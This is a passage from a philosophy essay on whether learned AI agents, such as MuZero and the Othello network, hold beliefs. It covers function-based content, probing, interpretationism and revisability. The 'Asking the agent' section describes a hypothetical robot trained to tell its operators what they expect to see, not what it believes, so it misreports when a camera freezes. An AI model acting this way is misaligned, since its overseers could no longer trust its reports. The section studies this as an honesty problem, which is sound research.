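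Model-based agents suggest that it can, at least in part. A planner can combine R with the robot's current goal, so that R leads to a right turn when the robot is delivering mail and a left turn when it is inspecting obstructions. Training can produce such a state by keeping whatever improves predictions across many actions. It is less clear how Dretske could account for knowledge that doesn't come and go. The charging robot's transition model always gives the door a 0.9 chance of being open. An open door doesn't trigger this number the way a red pellet triggers the bird's visual state.

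### What a state is for

Even if R has a function, we still need to know which one. Dretske illustrated the difficulty with certain ocean bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them upwards to their death. If the function of their magnets is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, this is a mistake. But if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, the magnets have worked as they should. Evolution can't have favoured one function without the other, because the bacteria find the sediment only by following the field. The same problem arises for the robot when the trolley is there but the corridor is clear. R is wrong if it means that the corridor is blocked, but right if it means that there is a trolley by the lift.

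Dretske answered that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting the same thing. Suppose the robot learns to enter R when it hears a vacuum cleaner or receives a message from another robot, as well as when it sees the trolley. All these cues indicate that the corridor is blocked. However, at any given time one could still say that R means "trolley, vacuum cleaner or message", and philosophers disagree about whether the ability to add further cues rules out this reading.

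Ruth Millikan, another philosopher who explains content by function, looks at how a representation is used. In her terms, a *producer* sends it and a *consumer* responds to it. *Teleosemantics* applies this to monkeys that run into the trees when they hear a leopard alarm, look up at an eagle alarm and look down at a snake alarm. Each call is true when the response to it would help the monkey survive. The producer and consumer can also be parts of one animal. A frog's visual system produces a signal when something small and dark moves past, and the frog's tongue darts out in response. This mechanism fed earlier frogs only when the signal coincided with food. Millikan concludes that the signal means food is present, and that a frog that snaps at a drifting speck of dirt has made a mistake.

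In the robot, the perceptual part of the network produces R and the planner consumes it. The planner's detours saved time in the past because the corridor was blocked. A yellow patch in the image would not by itself have made a detour worthwhile. R therefore means that the corridor is blocked, and it is false when the trolley is standing beside a clear corridor. Of the accounts so far, this one gives the most definite answer for a learned model, and the robot's training provides the history of success that the account requires.

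But the same reasoning can produce strange results. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the kimu, an imaginary species that the philosopher Paul Pietroski invented to make this point. Some kimu enter a certain brain state when they see red. They enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. This keeps them away from predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, which is the only reason the trait spreads. On Millikan's account, the state means that no predators are around, although the kimu are looking for something red.

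Reinforcement learning raises the same worry because training preserves whatever increases reward. R may mean only that a right turn will score better. If the planner uses R in several tasks with different rewards, we can reply that R represents the state of the corridor, since only that state explains why R is useful in all of them. If R has only ever served one task and caused one response, it is hard to see what could make one interpretation correct rather than the other.

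### Models that resemble their targets

Other accounts start from resemblance. *The Mind as a Predictive Modelling Engine* takes up the psychologist Kenneth Craik's idea that mental representations are idealised models which share their structure with what they represent and serve mainly to make predictions. On an accurate floor plan, for example, the lines meet where the corridors meet. The robot's transition model shares the building's structure if its states lead to one another as the places in the building do, and it misrepresents the building if it contains a route where there is a wall. This account works well for lasting knowledge, such as the 0.9 for the door, which was a problem for Dretske's account.

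Resemblance alone can't determine what a model represents. If the third and fourth floors have the same layout, the robot's model fits both equally well. The model represents the third floor because the robot learned it there and uses it to get around there, so an account based on resemblance also needs causes or functions. Millikan combines resemblance with function. In her example of the honeybee's dance, the length and direction of one part vary with the distance and direction of the nectar, and the bees that follow the dance find the nectar because of this correspondence.

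Many philosophers hold that a representation is a model because its structure resembles what it represents, which means that models have a special format. Butlin, with recent AI in mind, argues that content distinguishes models from other representations. The charging robot could store what it has learned as a table, a diagram with arrows or network weights that nobody can interpret. Any of these could represent what would happen if the robot went left, which is what a planner needs. A photograph of the passage resembles it closely but doesn't represent what would happen if the robot went left. For learned agents the content view seems preferable, since engineers can usually find out what a network predicts long before they understand its format. But the content view needs another account of where the content comes from.

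Pesonen, in *Rethinking mental representation through the epistemology of modeling*, denies that representation depends on truth or reference. Scientists learn a great deal from models that are literally false, such as simple equations for predator and prey populations. Pesonen thinks mental models likewise represent by being adequate for a purpose. This view may be right about many world models, but it would not make their states beliefs. A false belief is mistaken even when it is useful, whereas on Pesonen's view a false model that serves its purpose may have nothing wrong with it.

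### A model trained on reward, value and policy

MuZero, which searches with a learned model, is a hard case for all these accounts because nothing in its training requires its hidden states to match a position on the board. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) explain in *What model does MuZero learn?* that training takes a stretch of real play, runs the model through the same actions and corrects three predictions at every step. It trains the predicted reward to match the reward MuZero received, the predicted policy to match how often the search tried each move, and the predicted value to match the rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of what comes after them.

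The aim is a *value-equivalent* model, one that gives the right values for the policies in question, whatever else it leaves out. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts this among the main reasons for MuZero's importance. Suppose the charging robot gets no reward if the door in the left passage is closed, or if the door is open but the charger is broken. If nothing the robot could do next would change the reward, a value-equivalent model can use the same hidden state for both situations. It would predict the reward perfectly and contain no information about the door.

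He and colleagues tested how close MuZero comes to this aim. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on a spacecraft landing game and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They then gave each agent's model a sequence of actions and added up the rewards it predicted, giving later rewards less weight. The model's error was the difference between this total and what those actions earned in the game.

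The models' predictions about the agents' own way of playing were nearly perfect over a few steps but got worse over longer stretches. The models were also less accurate about sequences of actions that the agents were unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and the landing game, models saved early in training made large errors about the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent can't find a good plan by search if its model wrongly predicts that the plan will go badly.

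The researchers then had the agents plan without the learned move probabilities that normally guide MuZero's search. They also replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play, so that success would depend on the model. This unguided search worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though much less well than with a perfect model, and failed completely in the other two games. With the usual guidance, search did better than the move probabilities alone in Cart Pole and the landing game but not in Breakout. Guidance seems to help partly because it keeps the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

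These results are compatible with MuZero's success in long searches at Go, which relied on both the guidance and the value estimates. He and colleagues suggest that the model may help mainly by giving the network a richer way to represent values and policies. They call this speculation, and their three games had no chance events. Still, it somewhat supports the suspicion that MuZero's states only rank actions.

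The errors don't support this suspicion. A prediction that a sequence of moves will earn 7 points is about what would happen if they were made, so it is false if they would earn 5. MuZero's model can therefore misrepresent at least the reward. It remains uncertain whether the hidden states also represent the pole, the spacecraft or the bricks. A model that predicts rewards well over many possible actions probably has to keep track of some of these things, but only in as much detail as the rewards require.

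EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, also learns to predict its own next hidden state (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). After a move, it can compare the hidden state it predicted with the one it computes from the new observation. Its prediction can then be wrong about how the situation has changed even if the reward was as expected, so the findings about MuZero may not apply to EfficientZero.

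Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, argue more generally that representations in reinforcement learning are for successful action and should be judged by reward, not accuracy. They add that a forward model represents the algorithm's own formal environment, not things such as hands and leaves. Judging by reward seems right for a policy, which is good if it earns a lot of reward, but it fits the predictive part of an agent less well. If the charging robot predicts an open door, finds it closed and is given 10 points anyway because of a scoring fault, it has done well, but its prediction was still wrong.

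### States that describe and direct

Whether MuZero's states describe the world or rank actions depends partly on their direction of fit, meaning whether a mismatch between the state and the world should be corrected by changing the state or the world. MuZero's reward predictions have the same direction of fit as beliefs, since training changes them whenever they differ from the actual rewards.

Value estimates are harder to classify. Training revises them too, so they resemble beliefs about how much reward will follow. But a high value also makes the agent favour the action that leads to it, without any further desire. Millikan calls representations that describe and direct at once *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A simple example is a beaver slapping the water with its tail, which signals danger here and now and also sends other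 beavers diving for cover. A beaver that hears the splash need not first register the danger and then work out what to do.

The low score that the model-free robot gives to a left turn is a state of this kind. It both predicts a poor result and steers the robot away from the turn, and the robot can't keep the prediction while responding to it differently. If engineers began to reward the robot for inspecting obstructions, the robot would need new experience to change the score. A separate representation of the blocked corridor would still be correct, and the robot could use it for the new goal immediately.

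Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum discuss a similar problem in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* for theories that try to explain all action by predictions. On such a theory, someone drinks because they predict that they drink water when thirsty. To move them to act, this prediction has to resist evidence. Otherwise, they could conclude from a long thirst that it was false. But when they learn that the water is contaminated, the prediction has to change. If beliefs and desires are separate, the person can stop wanting the water without changing their other beliefs. Junker and colleagues note that reinforcement learning allows this separation because it represents and computes probabilities and values independently.

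MuZero only partly separates prediction from evaluation. Different functions predict the next state and estimate its value, but both work on hidden states that training has shaped around a single reward. If the aim of Go changed so that the player with less territory won, MuZero's hidden states might lack information that didn't matter under the old aim. A Dreamer agent's world model also learns to reconstruct what the agent observes, so it is more likely to keep information that the current task doesn't need. The model's states are therefore better candidates for beliefs, though the trained agent doesn't use the model to look ahead.

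### Hidden states in networks trained on value

Training on value can nevertheless produce more than values. Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues studied this in *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), using a task that other researchers had given to mice. The mouse smells an odour, and a drop of liquid follows 1.2 to 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drop always comes, and in the other it doesn't come in 10% of trials. In the second version, a mouse that is still waiting can't tell whether the drop is late or isn't coming.

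An engineer might solve this task by computing a belief state, here a probability for each of 25 hidden states, and calculating the expected reward from it. The researchers instead trained small recurrent networks, which carry information from one step to the next, to predict future reward directly. At each step, the networks received only the odour, the reward or nothing. The researchers gave them no information about the hidden states and didn't train them to match the belief state. After training, the networks' errors in predicting reward were almost the same as those of the belief-state method and followed the pattern that earlier work had found in the dopamine activity of mice.

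Hennig and colleagues then looked for the belief state inside the networks. A simple linear readout of the networks' activity accounted for 61% of the variation in the belief state in the first version of the task and 67% in the second, up from 38% and 41% before training. The increase is notable because the networks had learned to produce only one number, the expected reward, while the belief state consists of 25 numbers.

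The activity also changed over time in a similar way. In the second version, the belief state should return to what it was before the odour after 2.8 seconds without a drop. The activity of the trained networks returned at about that time. Networks trained on the first version, where a drop always came, all took longer.

Two further results are reasons for caution. Hennig and colleagues found that networks with only two units could predict reward accurately, although the belief state was much harder to read out from them. Good predictions of reward therefore don't require anything like a full belief state. They could also read out the belief state from suitable networks whose internal connections they had not trained. A large untrained network reacts to its inputs in so many ways that one can train a readout to extract almost any signal from it. Changes in the networks' activity over time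 were a better test, since they resembled those of the belief state only in trained networks.

The study makes it plausible that an agent trained on reward learns to track facts it has never received direct feedback about. It doesn't settle whether the internal states that track these facts also represent them. A follower of Dretske would ask what those states control, and in this task they controlled only a prediction of reward, since the networks took no actions.

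### Probing and intervention

*Probing* a network shows only that its activity correlates with something, so probing alone can't establish what the activity represents. An *intervention* on the activity, as with the altered routes in Sokoban, can add evidence that the network uses what the probe found. The best-known example of combining the two methods involves Othello, a board game in which players place discs on a grid and flip their opponent's discs by trapping them in a line.

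Kenneth Li and colleagues published the original experiments in 2022 as *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a small language model on lists of Othello moves, with no information about the rules or the board. It learned to continue a game with almost always legal moves. The researchers trained probes to determine from the network's activity whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about a fifth of the squares wrong. More complex probes got only about 2% wrong, but they might themselves be computing the board from information about the moves.

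Li and colleagues therefore changed the network's activity until the probe classified a particular disc as the other colour. The network then predicted mostly moves that would be legal on the altered board. If it had been choosing moves by a method unrelated to the board, the change should not have had any orderly effect. The result held even for arrangements of discs that could never arise in a real game, so the network can't simply have been recalling similar games.

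In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that linear probes work very well after all if they are trained to classify discs as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white". The network plays both sides in turn, so this is a natural way for it to keep track of the discs. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers were looking for the wrong categories.

The Othello network meets Dretske's conditions fairly well. Some of its states correlate with the discs, and training gave those states control over the output, presumably because information about where the discs are helps to predict legal moves. When the researchers flip a disc in the network's activity but not in the game, the network misrepresents the board, and its later moves are errors for that reason.

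The Sokoban studies have since extended both methods to reinforcement learning, while newer work on Othello qualifies the original findings. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested what a trained network carries over to new tasks. When they trained Othello networks further to reconstruct the board, the networks sometimes got discs wrong but produced a board with the same legal moves as the real one. These networks seem to have learned to distinguish boards mainly where the difference affected the next move. This is close to value equivalence, although the Othello networks had learned from moves, not rewards. In such a network, a state we would describe as "there is a black disc on this square" may have a vaguer content that covers several boards allowing the same moves.

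## Whether beliefs can be read from behaviour alone

Researchers had to look inside the Sokoban and Othello networks to find out what they represented, but we work out what other people believe from what they say and do. Some philosophers accept *interpretationism*, the view that having beliefs is nothing more than behaving in a way that ascribing those beliefs explains well. If interpretationism is right, we can decide whether the delivery robot believes that the left corridor is blocked without settling what its internal state R means, or even whether it has such a state.

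### The intentional stance

The best-known version of the view that beliefs can be read from behaviour comes from Daniel Dennett. To take the *intentional stance* towards something is to treat it as having beliefs and goals, and to expect it to do what makes sense given them. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. If we treat the bear as having this belief, we can predict something about its behaviour in a warmer climate. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour we can predict "usefully and voluminously" in this way (quoted in List, 2025, *Can AI systems have free will?*).

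The words "usefully and voluminously" matter because one can find goals and beliefs to fit anything. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved a version of this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They count an interpretation as permissible if no other behaviour would better achieve the goal we ascribe to the system, given the environment we say it believes it is in. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, though it may be trivial, and most have many. For example, we can interpret a stone as having a goal that any behaviour would achieve. An interpretationist therefore has to say what makes an interpretation good enough.

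List argues that we should ascribe agency where we can't explain the behaviour well without it. A thermostat doesn't qualify, because we can explain it as a simple mechanism, and neither does a basic chess computer, because a fixed rule that takes each position to the next explains its play equally well. We often have no workable way to explain what people do without appealing to their beliefs and goals, and List thinks the same could be true of a sufficiently complex AI system. He treats our need for the intentional stance as evidence of a real capacity, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, whereas Dennett defines agency by that need.

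Whether we need beliefs and goals to explain a system depends partly on how much we know about it. As researchers worked out how routes grow and compete inside the Sokoban network, its moves became easier to explain mechanically, but the network itself didn't change. On List's view, these discoveries removed some evidence that the network was an agent, which avoids the awkward consequence that they could stop it from being one. But if our explanations are only evidence, something else has to make the system an agent, and a realist will want to know what it is.

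### The lookup-table objection

Realists about belief hold that beliefs are internal states that have content and help to produce behaviour. Their best-known argument against interpretationism is a thought experiment that the philosopher Ned Block published in 1981. He imagined a machine that converses by finding each reply in a stored list of all the sensible conversations of a certain length. Its replies would be as intelligent as a person's, but it would only look them up.

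A delivery robot of this kind would store a table of every sequence of observations it could receive, each with the action that the robot with a world model would take. If there are ten possible observations at each step, a run of 20 steps needs about 10²⁰ entries. The two robots always make the same turns, so the intentional stance works equally well for both. But the table has no state that stands for the blocked corridor and guides the robot on many different mornings, because each entry is for one exact history and has no connection with the others. A realist concludes that this robot has no beliefs, and therefore that good predictions from the intentional stance can't be enough for belief.

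Interpretationists can reply that nobody could build such a robot. A real agent has limited memory and experience, so it must use what it learned in old situations to handle new ones, and this requires some kind of compact internal organisation. If so, behaviour is good evidence about the internal organisation of any agent we are likely to meet. A realist can accept this and still argue that if the table robot lacks beliefs *because* it lacks the right organisation, then having beliefs depends on that organisation and not only on behaviour.

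The bolder reply is that the table robot does have beliefs. Somebody had to work out the right action for every history, and the best way to predict the robot would still be to consider what it believes and wants. This reply is consistent, but the knowledge that went into the table might belong only to its author. The reply is unlikely to persuade people who share Block's intuition.

### Recovering a model from choices

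The dispute leaves open how much we can learn about an agent's model from its behaviour, a question that mathematics can partly answer. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of goals, one can calculate how its environment works just from the actions it would choose.

The proof assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two possible actions, and that the agent can always see which state it is in. It also assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that these probabilities never change. Finally, the agent must be able to get from any state to any other, though perhaps only after many attempts.

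The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, always the same one for the same input. A simple goal is to reach a certain state or take a certain action, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can be put in sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*, *n*. They can also be joined by "or". The agent must be competent at every goal up to depth *n*, which means its chance of success is at least 1 − *δ* times the best chance any policy could have. If the best policy would succeed 80% of the time and *δ* is 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about the agent's design or training, and don't require its preferences to satisfy the usual axioms of rationality.

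To recover a probability, they give the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose the charging robot is at its fork and we want to know how often the door in the left passage is open. The robot has to try the left passage ten times, returning to the fork between tries. It can succeed either by first turning left and then finding the door open *at most k* times, or by first turning right and then finding it open *more than k* times. The first turn doesn't count as one of the ten tries, but it shows which result the robot is pursuing.

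When *k* is 0, "more than *k*" is the easier goal for most doors, and when *k* is 10, "at most *k*" is certain to succeed. A competent robot therefore switches from one to the other as we raise *k*, at a point that depends on the door. If the door is open 90% of the time, then at *k* = 8 the chance of finding it open more than eight times is 0.736 and the chance of at most eight is 0.264, so the robot should begin with a right turn. At *k* = 9 the chances are 0.349 and 0.651, so it should begin with a left turn. Dividing the switching point, 9, by the ten tries gives an estimate of 0.9.

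It is partly luck that the estimate is exactly right. The robot would also switch at 9 if the door were open 85% or 92% of the time. More tries give a finer estimate, and ten tries correspond to a depth of 21, because each try adds two steps to the sequence and the opening turn adds one. If *P* is the true probability and *P̂* is the estimate, the theorem gives this limit on the error:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ]

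For a perfect robot, with *δ* = 0, the error is at most √(0.18/20), or about 0.095, after ten tries and at most 0.03 after 100. When *δ* is small and *n* is large, the error shrinks faster, as the sum of a term proportional to *δ*/√*n* and one proportional to 1/*n*.

A less competent robot may switch at the wrong point. With *δ* = 0.5, it could still begin with a right turn at *k* = 9, because 0.349 is more than half of 0.651. It would then switch at 10, and we would conclude that the door is always open. The limit on the error is therefore higher, at about 0.134. But for any *δ* below 1, we can make the estimate as accurate as we like if the agent stays that competent on long enough goals. This holds even for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best policy.

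Rare events are an exception. For an event that happens 1% of the time, the limit at depth 21 is about 0.03, three times the event's probability. An agent can therefore be competent at these goals and still be badly wrong about how often a rare accident occurs.

The result also depends on goals that take more than one step. Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent cares only about what happens immediately after its next action, we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its choices, even if they are perfect. Suppose every action has the same effects. Then whatever the agent does is optimal, whether the charger comes next with a probability of 0.9 or 0.1. Such an agent could still have a detailed world model, but it doesn't need one to choose well, and we can't infer from its choices that it has one.

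Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those that had learned from 10,000. The method worked well on average even though all the agents failed completely at some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's assumption about competence. It used only the agents' choices, but these agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it, so we can't tell from this test what we would find inside a capable agent that had learned without one.

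### Containing a model and using one

When Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents *contain* world models, they mean that one can work out a model from the agent's policy, whether or not the agent consults it. Their proof treats the policy as a function from histories and goals to actions, and a lookup table is such a function. If we gave the table robot a separate set of entries for every goal, it would contain a world model in the same sense as any other capable agent.

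A small table can show the difference. Suppose a robot has eleven stored entries for the either-or goals, and they make it begin with a right turn for *k* from 0 to 8 and a left turn for 9 and 10. From the switching point, we can work out that the door is open about 90% of the time. The robot never does this, and it has no state that represents how often the door is open. If the door began to stick, no single change would correct all the entries that had become wrong. Richens and colleagues accept the general point, writing that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses the model, for example to plan, and that it supports no deeper claims about what the agent knows.

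The theorem therefore helps interpretationists more directly than realists. One worry about interpretationism was that too many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour. Here we know the goals because we set them, and the agent is good at achieving them, so its choices fit only a narrow range of beliefs about the door. An interpretationist who ascribes a probability of about 0.9 isn't merely choosing a convenient description.

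Realists do have a reason to look inside a network. Its actions depend on its internal activity, so whatever we can recover from the actions must be present in that activity in some form. But it might be scattered like the eleven entries. To find out whether a single state carries the information and guides many choices, researchers would need interventions like those in Sokoban. Richens and colleagues suspect that such tests are circular, because they require the agent to respond sensibly when someone alters its model, which seems to assume that it has one. That criticism would be fair if the researchers had assumed the agent would respond this way, but in Sokoban they tested whether it did, and some of their interventions mostly failed.

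Beliefs can also be false, and this limits what interpretationists can take from the theorem. The theorem recovers the *true* probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. Suppose the robot treats the door as open 60% of the time and plans perfectly on that basis. It will switch at *k* = 6 and pursue "at most six", which has a 1.3% chance of success with the real door, when it could have had a 98.7% chance. A robot that performs this badly isn't competent in the theorem's sense, so the theorem gives almost no information about it.

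Richens and colleagues offer a second version for such cases, which assumes that the agent does well by the standards of its *own* model. The same procedure then recovers that model, in this case a probability of about 0.6. This is much closer to reading a belief from behaviour, but as they point out, it amounts to assuming that the agent has a world model and acts consistently with it. We can therefore use the second version to find out what the robot believes if it has beliefs about the door, but not whether it has any.

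### Models that are accurate in places

The theorem requires an agent to be competent at every goal up to a fixed depth, which is hard to meet because real agents are good at some things and bad at others. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved in *World Models in Pieces* that, without a limit on depth, no suboptimal agent can meet this requirement if it chooses by looking only at the current state and the goal. For any level of competence short of total failure, there is some goal, perhaps a very long one, at which such an agent does worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, but it means we can't simply keep increasing the depth to get a more accurate model, because the agent may not be competent at the deeper goals.

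Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time, using goals for which the best chance of success depends only on that transition, and ask whether the agent is competent at those goals. Their either-or goals also differ slightly. The charging robot would choose between finding the door open exactly eight times in ten and exactly nine, then between exactly nine and exactly ten. The chances for eight, nine and ten are 0.194, 0.387 and 0.349, so it should prefer nine both times. These choices place the probability between 9/11 and 10/11, with a midpoint of 0.864.

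If *n* is now the number of tries and *δ* is below 0.5, the error for a transition that passes their test is limited by:

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ 1 / (2(*n* + 1)(1 − 2*δ*)) + *δP*(1 − *P*) / (1 − 2*δ*)

For a perfect robot with ten tries, this is about 0.045, less than half of the 0.095 that the original theorem allows with as many tries. But to pass a transition, the test has to check that the true probability lies in the range that the agent's choices suggest, so someone must already know that probability or have a good estimate of it. The method is therefore useful for auditing an agent in a simulator, but much less useful for finding out what it believes about something we don't know ourselves.

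In a maze with 625 states, Lu and colleagues put a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed it. The agent reliably fetched the key and opened the door, but it often got stuck in loops when it had to write on the paper. An interpretationist could naturally say that this agent has accurate beliefs about some parts of the maze and not others.

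However, failure is harder to interpret than success. Lu and colleagues also proved that if a policy does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same policy does well. The robot that switches at 6 may be a good planner with a false belief about the door, or it may have the right probability and plan badly. Its choices in this series fit both explanations equally well. Lu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about the agent's model of a transition that fails their test.

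### Different models behind the same behaviour

Even perfect planning wouldn't remove all the uncertainty. Bellot and colleagues assume that an agent has a causal model of its environment, that the model is right about the effects of every decision available in training, and that the agent always chooses what the model rates as best. Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B, for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. Patients differ in ways that nobody records. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level.

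The example has two possible models for the AI. They agree about everything one could observe in training, including how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure, but they disagree about patients who take the second drug:

| | A, in training | B, in training | A, with the second drug | B, with the second drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 60% | 20% | 80% |
| Second model | 40% | 60% | 80% | 40% |

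In training, the AI prescribes B whichever model it has. For the new patients, the first model still favours B but the second favours A, so we can't tell from the AI's record which treatment it will choose.

Behaviour is sometimes more informative. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when observers can rule out at least one decision in the new situation. The condition is easier to satisfy if the situation was already common in training. Watching the agent in several environments also narrows the range of models it might have. But if the agent learns only that something has changed, and not how, no amount of data from the old environment rules out any decision.

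This is compatible with the theorem about general agents, which applies to environments where the agent can see everything relevant. In the medical case, the two models differ in how hidden causes work, and Richens and colleagues do not settle what a capable agent would have to learn about such causes.

An interpretationist can accept the medical example quite easily. How the AI *would* treat patients on the second drug is one of its dispositions, so its full set of dispositions distinguishes the two models even if its behaviour so far doesn't. Fairness is a harder case. Bellot and colleagues ask whether, according to the agent's model, a patient would have done equally well after the same decision if they had belonged to a different social group. They prove that the agent's behaviour in the training environment is always compatible with the answer "yes", and also with models in which the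 outcomes differ greatly. A realist will say that the agent may still have one of these models rather than the other. An interpretationist has to find further behaviour that would separate them, or accept that there is no fact about what the agent believes here.

### Asking the agent

If we can't work out what an agent believes from its choices, we might train it to tell us. *Eliciting latent knowledge* is the problem of training a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on an agent's behaviour can't guarantee honest reports, even if all the feedback during training is correct.

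Suppose operators ask the charging robot whether the door is open and reward it when its answer agrees with what they see on a camera. An honest robot reports what is most probable according to its own model. Another robot predicts what the operators will conclude and says that. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind an *evaluation simulator*. The camera works throughout training, so both robots give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Later, the camera freezes on an image of the open door. If the door is now closed and both robots can tell, only the honest robot says it is closed.

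The theorem shows only that training may produce the evaluation simulator. It applies if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training, and if the training method does not favour some of the agents that are fully capable in the training situations over others. If the evaluator already makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, the outcome is worse, because under some further conditions on the environment every fully capable agent is an evaluation simulator.

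Friedl and colleagues also generously assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that each question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it directly observes. Because they represent the agent's beliefs as a causal model from the start, the proof can't show that an agent has beliefs, only that its answers may not report them if it does. The theorem might not apply to a method that examined the agent's internal states and favoured honest agents, because such a method would no longer treat the two robots the same.

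This gives realists a good practical argument for looking inside, but it doesn't refute interpretationism, which also counts what agents do as evidence of what they believe. If the second robot tells the operators that the door is open and then drives to the slow charger on the right, its driving is evidence that it takes the door to be closed. We trust people's actions over their words in similar cases. But this only works when the belief makes a difference to some action and we know what the agent is trying to achieve.

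### Where coherence comes from

In all these cases, an interpretationist looks for one set of beliefs and goals that makes sense of many actions. Suppose the charging robot pursued "at most three" when *k* was 3 but "more than eight" when *k* was 8. No single probability for the door would explain both choices, so we would have no good reason to ascribe one. For an interpretationist, therefore, some coherence is part of what it means to have beliefs.

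Realists can't assume that an agent's representations fit together. The philosopher Nicholas Shea points out in *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of one of his papers, that if representations are real internal states, each can have content whether or not it fits with the others. A robot might have one model for charging trips that gives a door a 0.9 chance of being open, and another for mail deliveries that gives the same door a 0.2 chance. On accounts that derive content from training and use, both states can represent the door. Yet the robot would rely on the door being open when it went to charge and avoid it when it delivered mail, so it would be odd to say without qualification that it believed the door was usually open.

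Shea's own claim is that realists who explain agency by internal representations should also require the system to have ways of keeping its representations consistent and its actions from undermining each other. His example is someone at a buffet who wants to eat a lot but also wants to keep the respect of friends. If this person put food first at one moment and status first at the next, they might achieve neither, however well they planned each step. Shea adds that the risk grows as planning becomes more sophisticated, because one action can then defeat the purpose of another in more ways. He doesn't treat this as an argument against realism, and he doesn't demand perfect coherence, which people don't have either.

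The requirement seems reasonable for belief too, and researchers looking for beliefs in language models often test for coherence. A robot can meet part of the requirement by using the same world model for every task, as Dreamer 4 does. A charging robot with this design would have only one estimate for the door, so if the estimate was wrong for charging, it would be wrong for deliveries too.

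## Whether world models respond to evidence

A robot that uses one estimate of the door for every task will repeat any error in that estimate across all of them, unless it can correct the estimate. Many philosophers think a capacity for correction is part of what makes a state a belief. A state is *evidence-sensitive* if it changes in the appropriate direction when evidence for or against its content arrives. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge will normally stop believing it on finding the fridge empty, whereas someone playing a game with a child can keep pretending there is milk.

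### Why beliefs might have to be revisable

Philosophers often treat this condition as obvious, but Helton argues for it in *The Revisability View of Belief*. On Helton's view, a state is a belief only if its holder could rationally revise it in response to any available evidence against it that is strong enough. The revision must be possible given how the holder's mind works, but the holder doesn't have to be able to revise the state at will. The view places no condition on how beliefs are formed, so a belief formed on a whim can qualify.

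A revision of a belief is rational only if it is a response to the evidence, goes in the right direction and comes about in a normal way. Helton imagines someone who believes that there are no extraterrestrials and then reads in a reliable newspaper that the government has captured one. The revision is rational if the report persuades them to give up the belief, but not if the shock makes them fall off their chair and the blow to the head happens to wipe out the belief. Becoming less confident in a belief also counts as revising it.

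The argument has two main premises. The first is that rationality requires people to revise a belief when they have strong evidence against it, though other evidence may outweigh this requirement. The second is that rationality can't require people to do something their minds are incapable of. It follows that people can revise any belief that conflicts with strong evidence they have. If someone couldn't revise a state in this situation, it would have to be something other than a belief, such as an assumption or a pretence.

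The first premise reflects a real difference between belief and other attitudes. Someone who imagines that she rules Sweden to get through a dull talk has excellent evidence that she doesn't, but she isn't being irrational. Helton supports the second premise by pointing out that we don't fault two-month-old babies for failing to notice that a drawing of a human body is wrong, or people who can't read Mandarin for missing a contradiction between a Mandarin text and its translation.

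These examples support the second premise less well than they seem to. The baby and the English reader can't take in the evidence, so we could excuse them simply because they don't have it in any useful sense. But if someone understands the evidence perfectly and still can't change their mind, it isn't strange to say that they ought to change it.

In *Belief and the failure to act or infer*, Levy defends the view that beliefs are sensitive to evidence without appealing to any principle about what people ought to do. Levy thinks the function of beliefs is to guide behaviour, which they can do only if they represent the world accurately. An animal looking for food needs to know what is edible and where it is, and a state that stayed the same when the food ran out would soon mislead it. This argument suits robots better, because it is easier to say what a robot's estimates are for than what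 rationality requires of a robot. But it supports a weaker conclusion. Just as a damaged heart is still a heart, a state that has stopped responding to evidence might still be a belief, though one that no longer works properly.

### Delusions and stubborn convictions

Some convictions hardly respond to evidence. People with the Capgras delusion, for example, are convinced that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and may stay convinced whatever anyone else says. Helton lists Lisa Bortolotti, Tim Bayne and Elisabeth Pacherie among the philosophers who accept that people may be unable to revise some of their beliefs.

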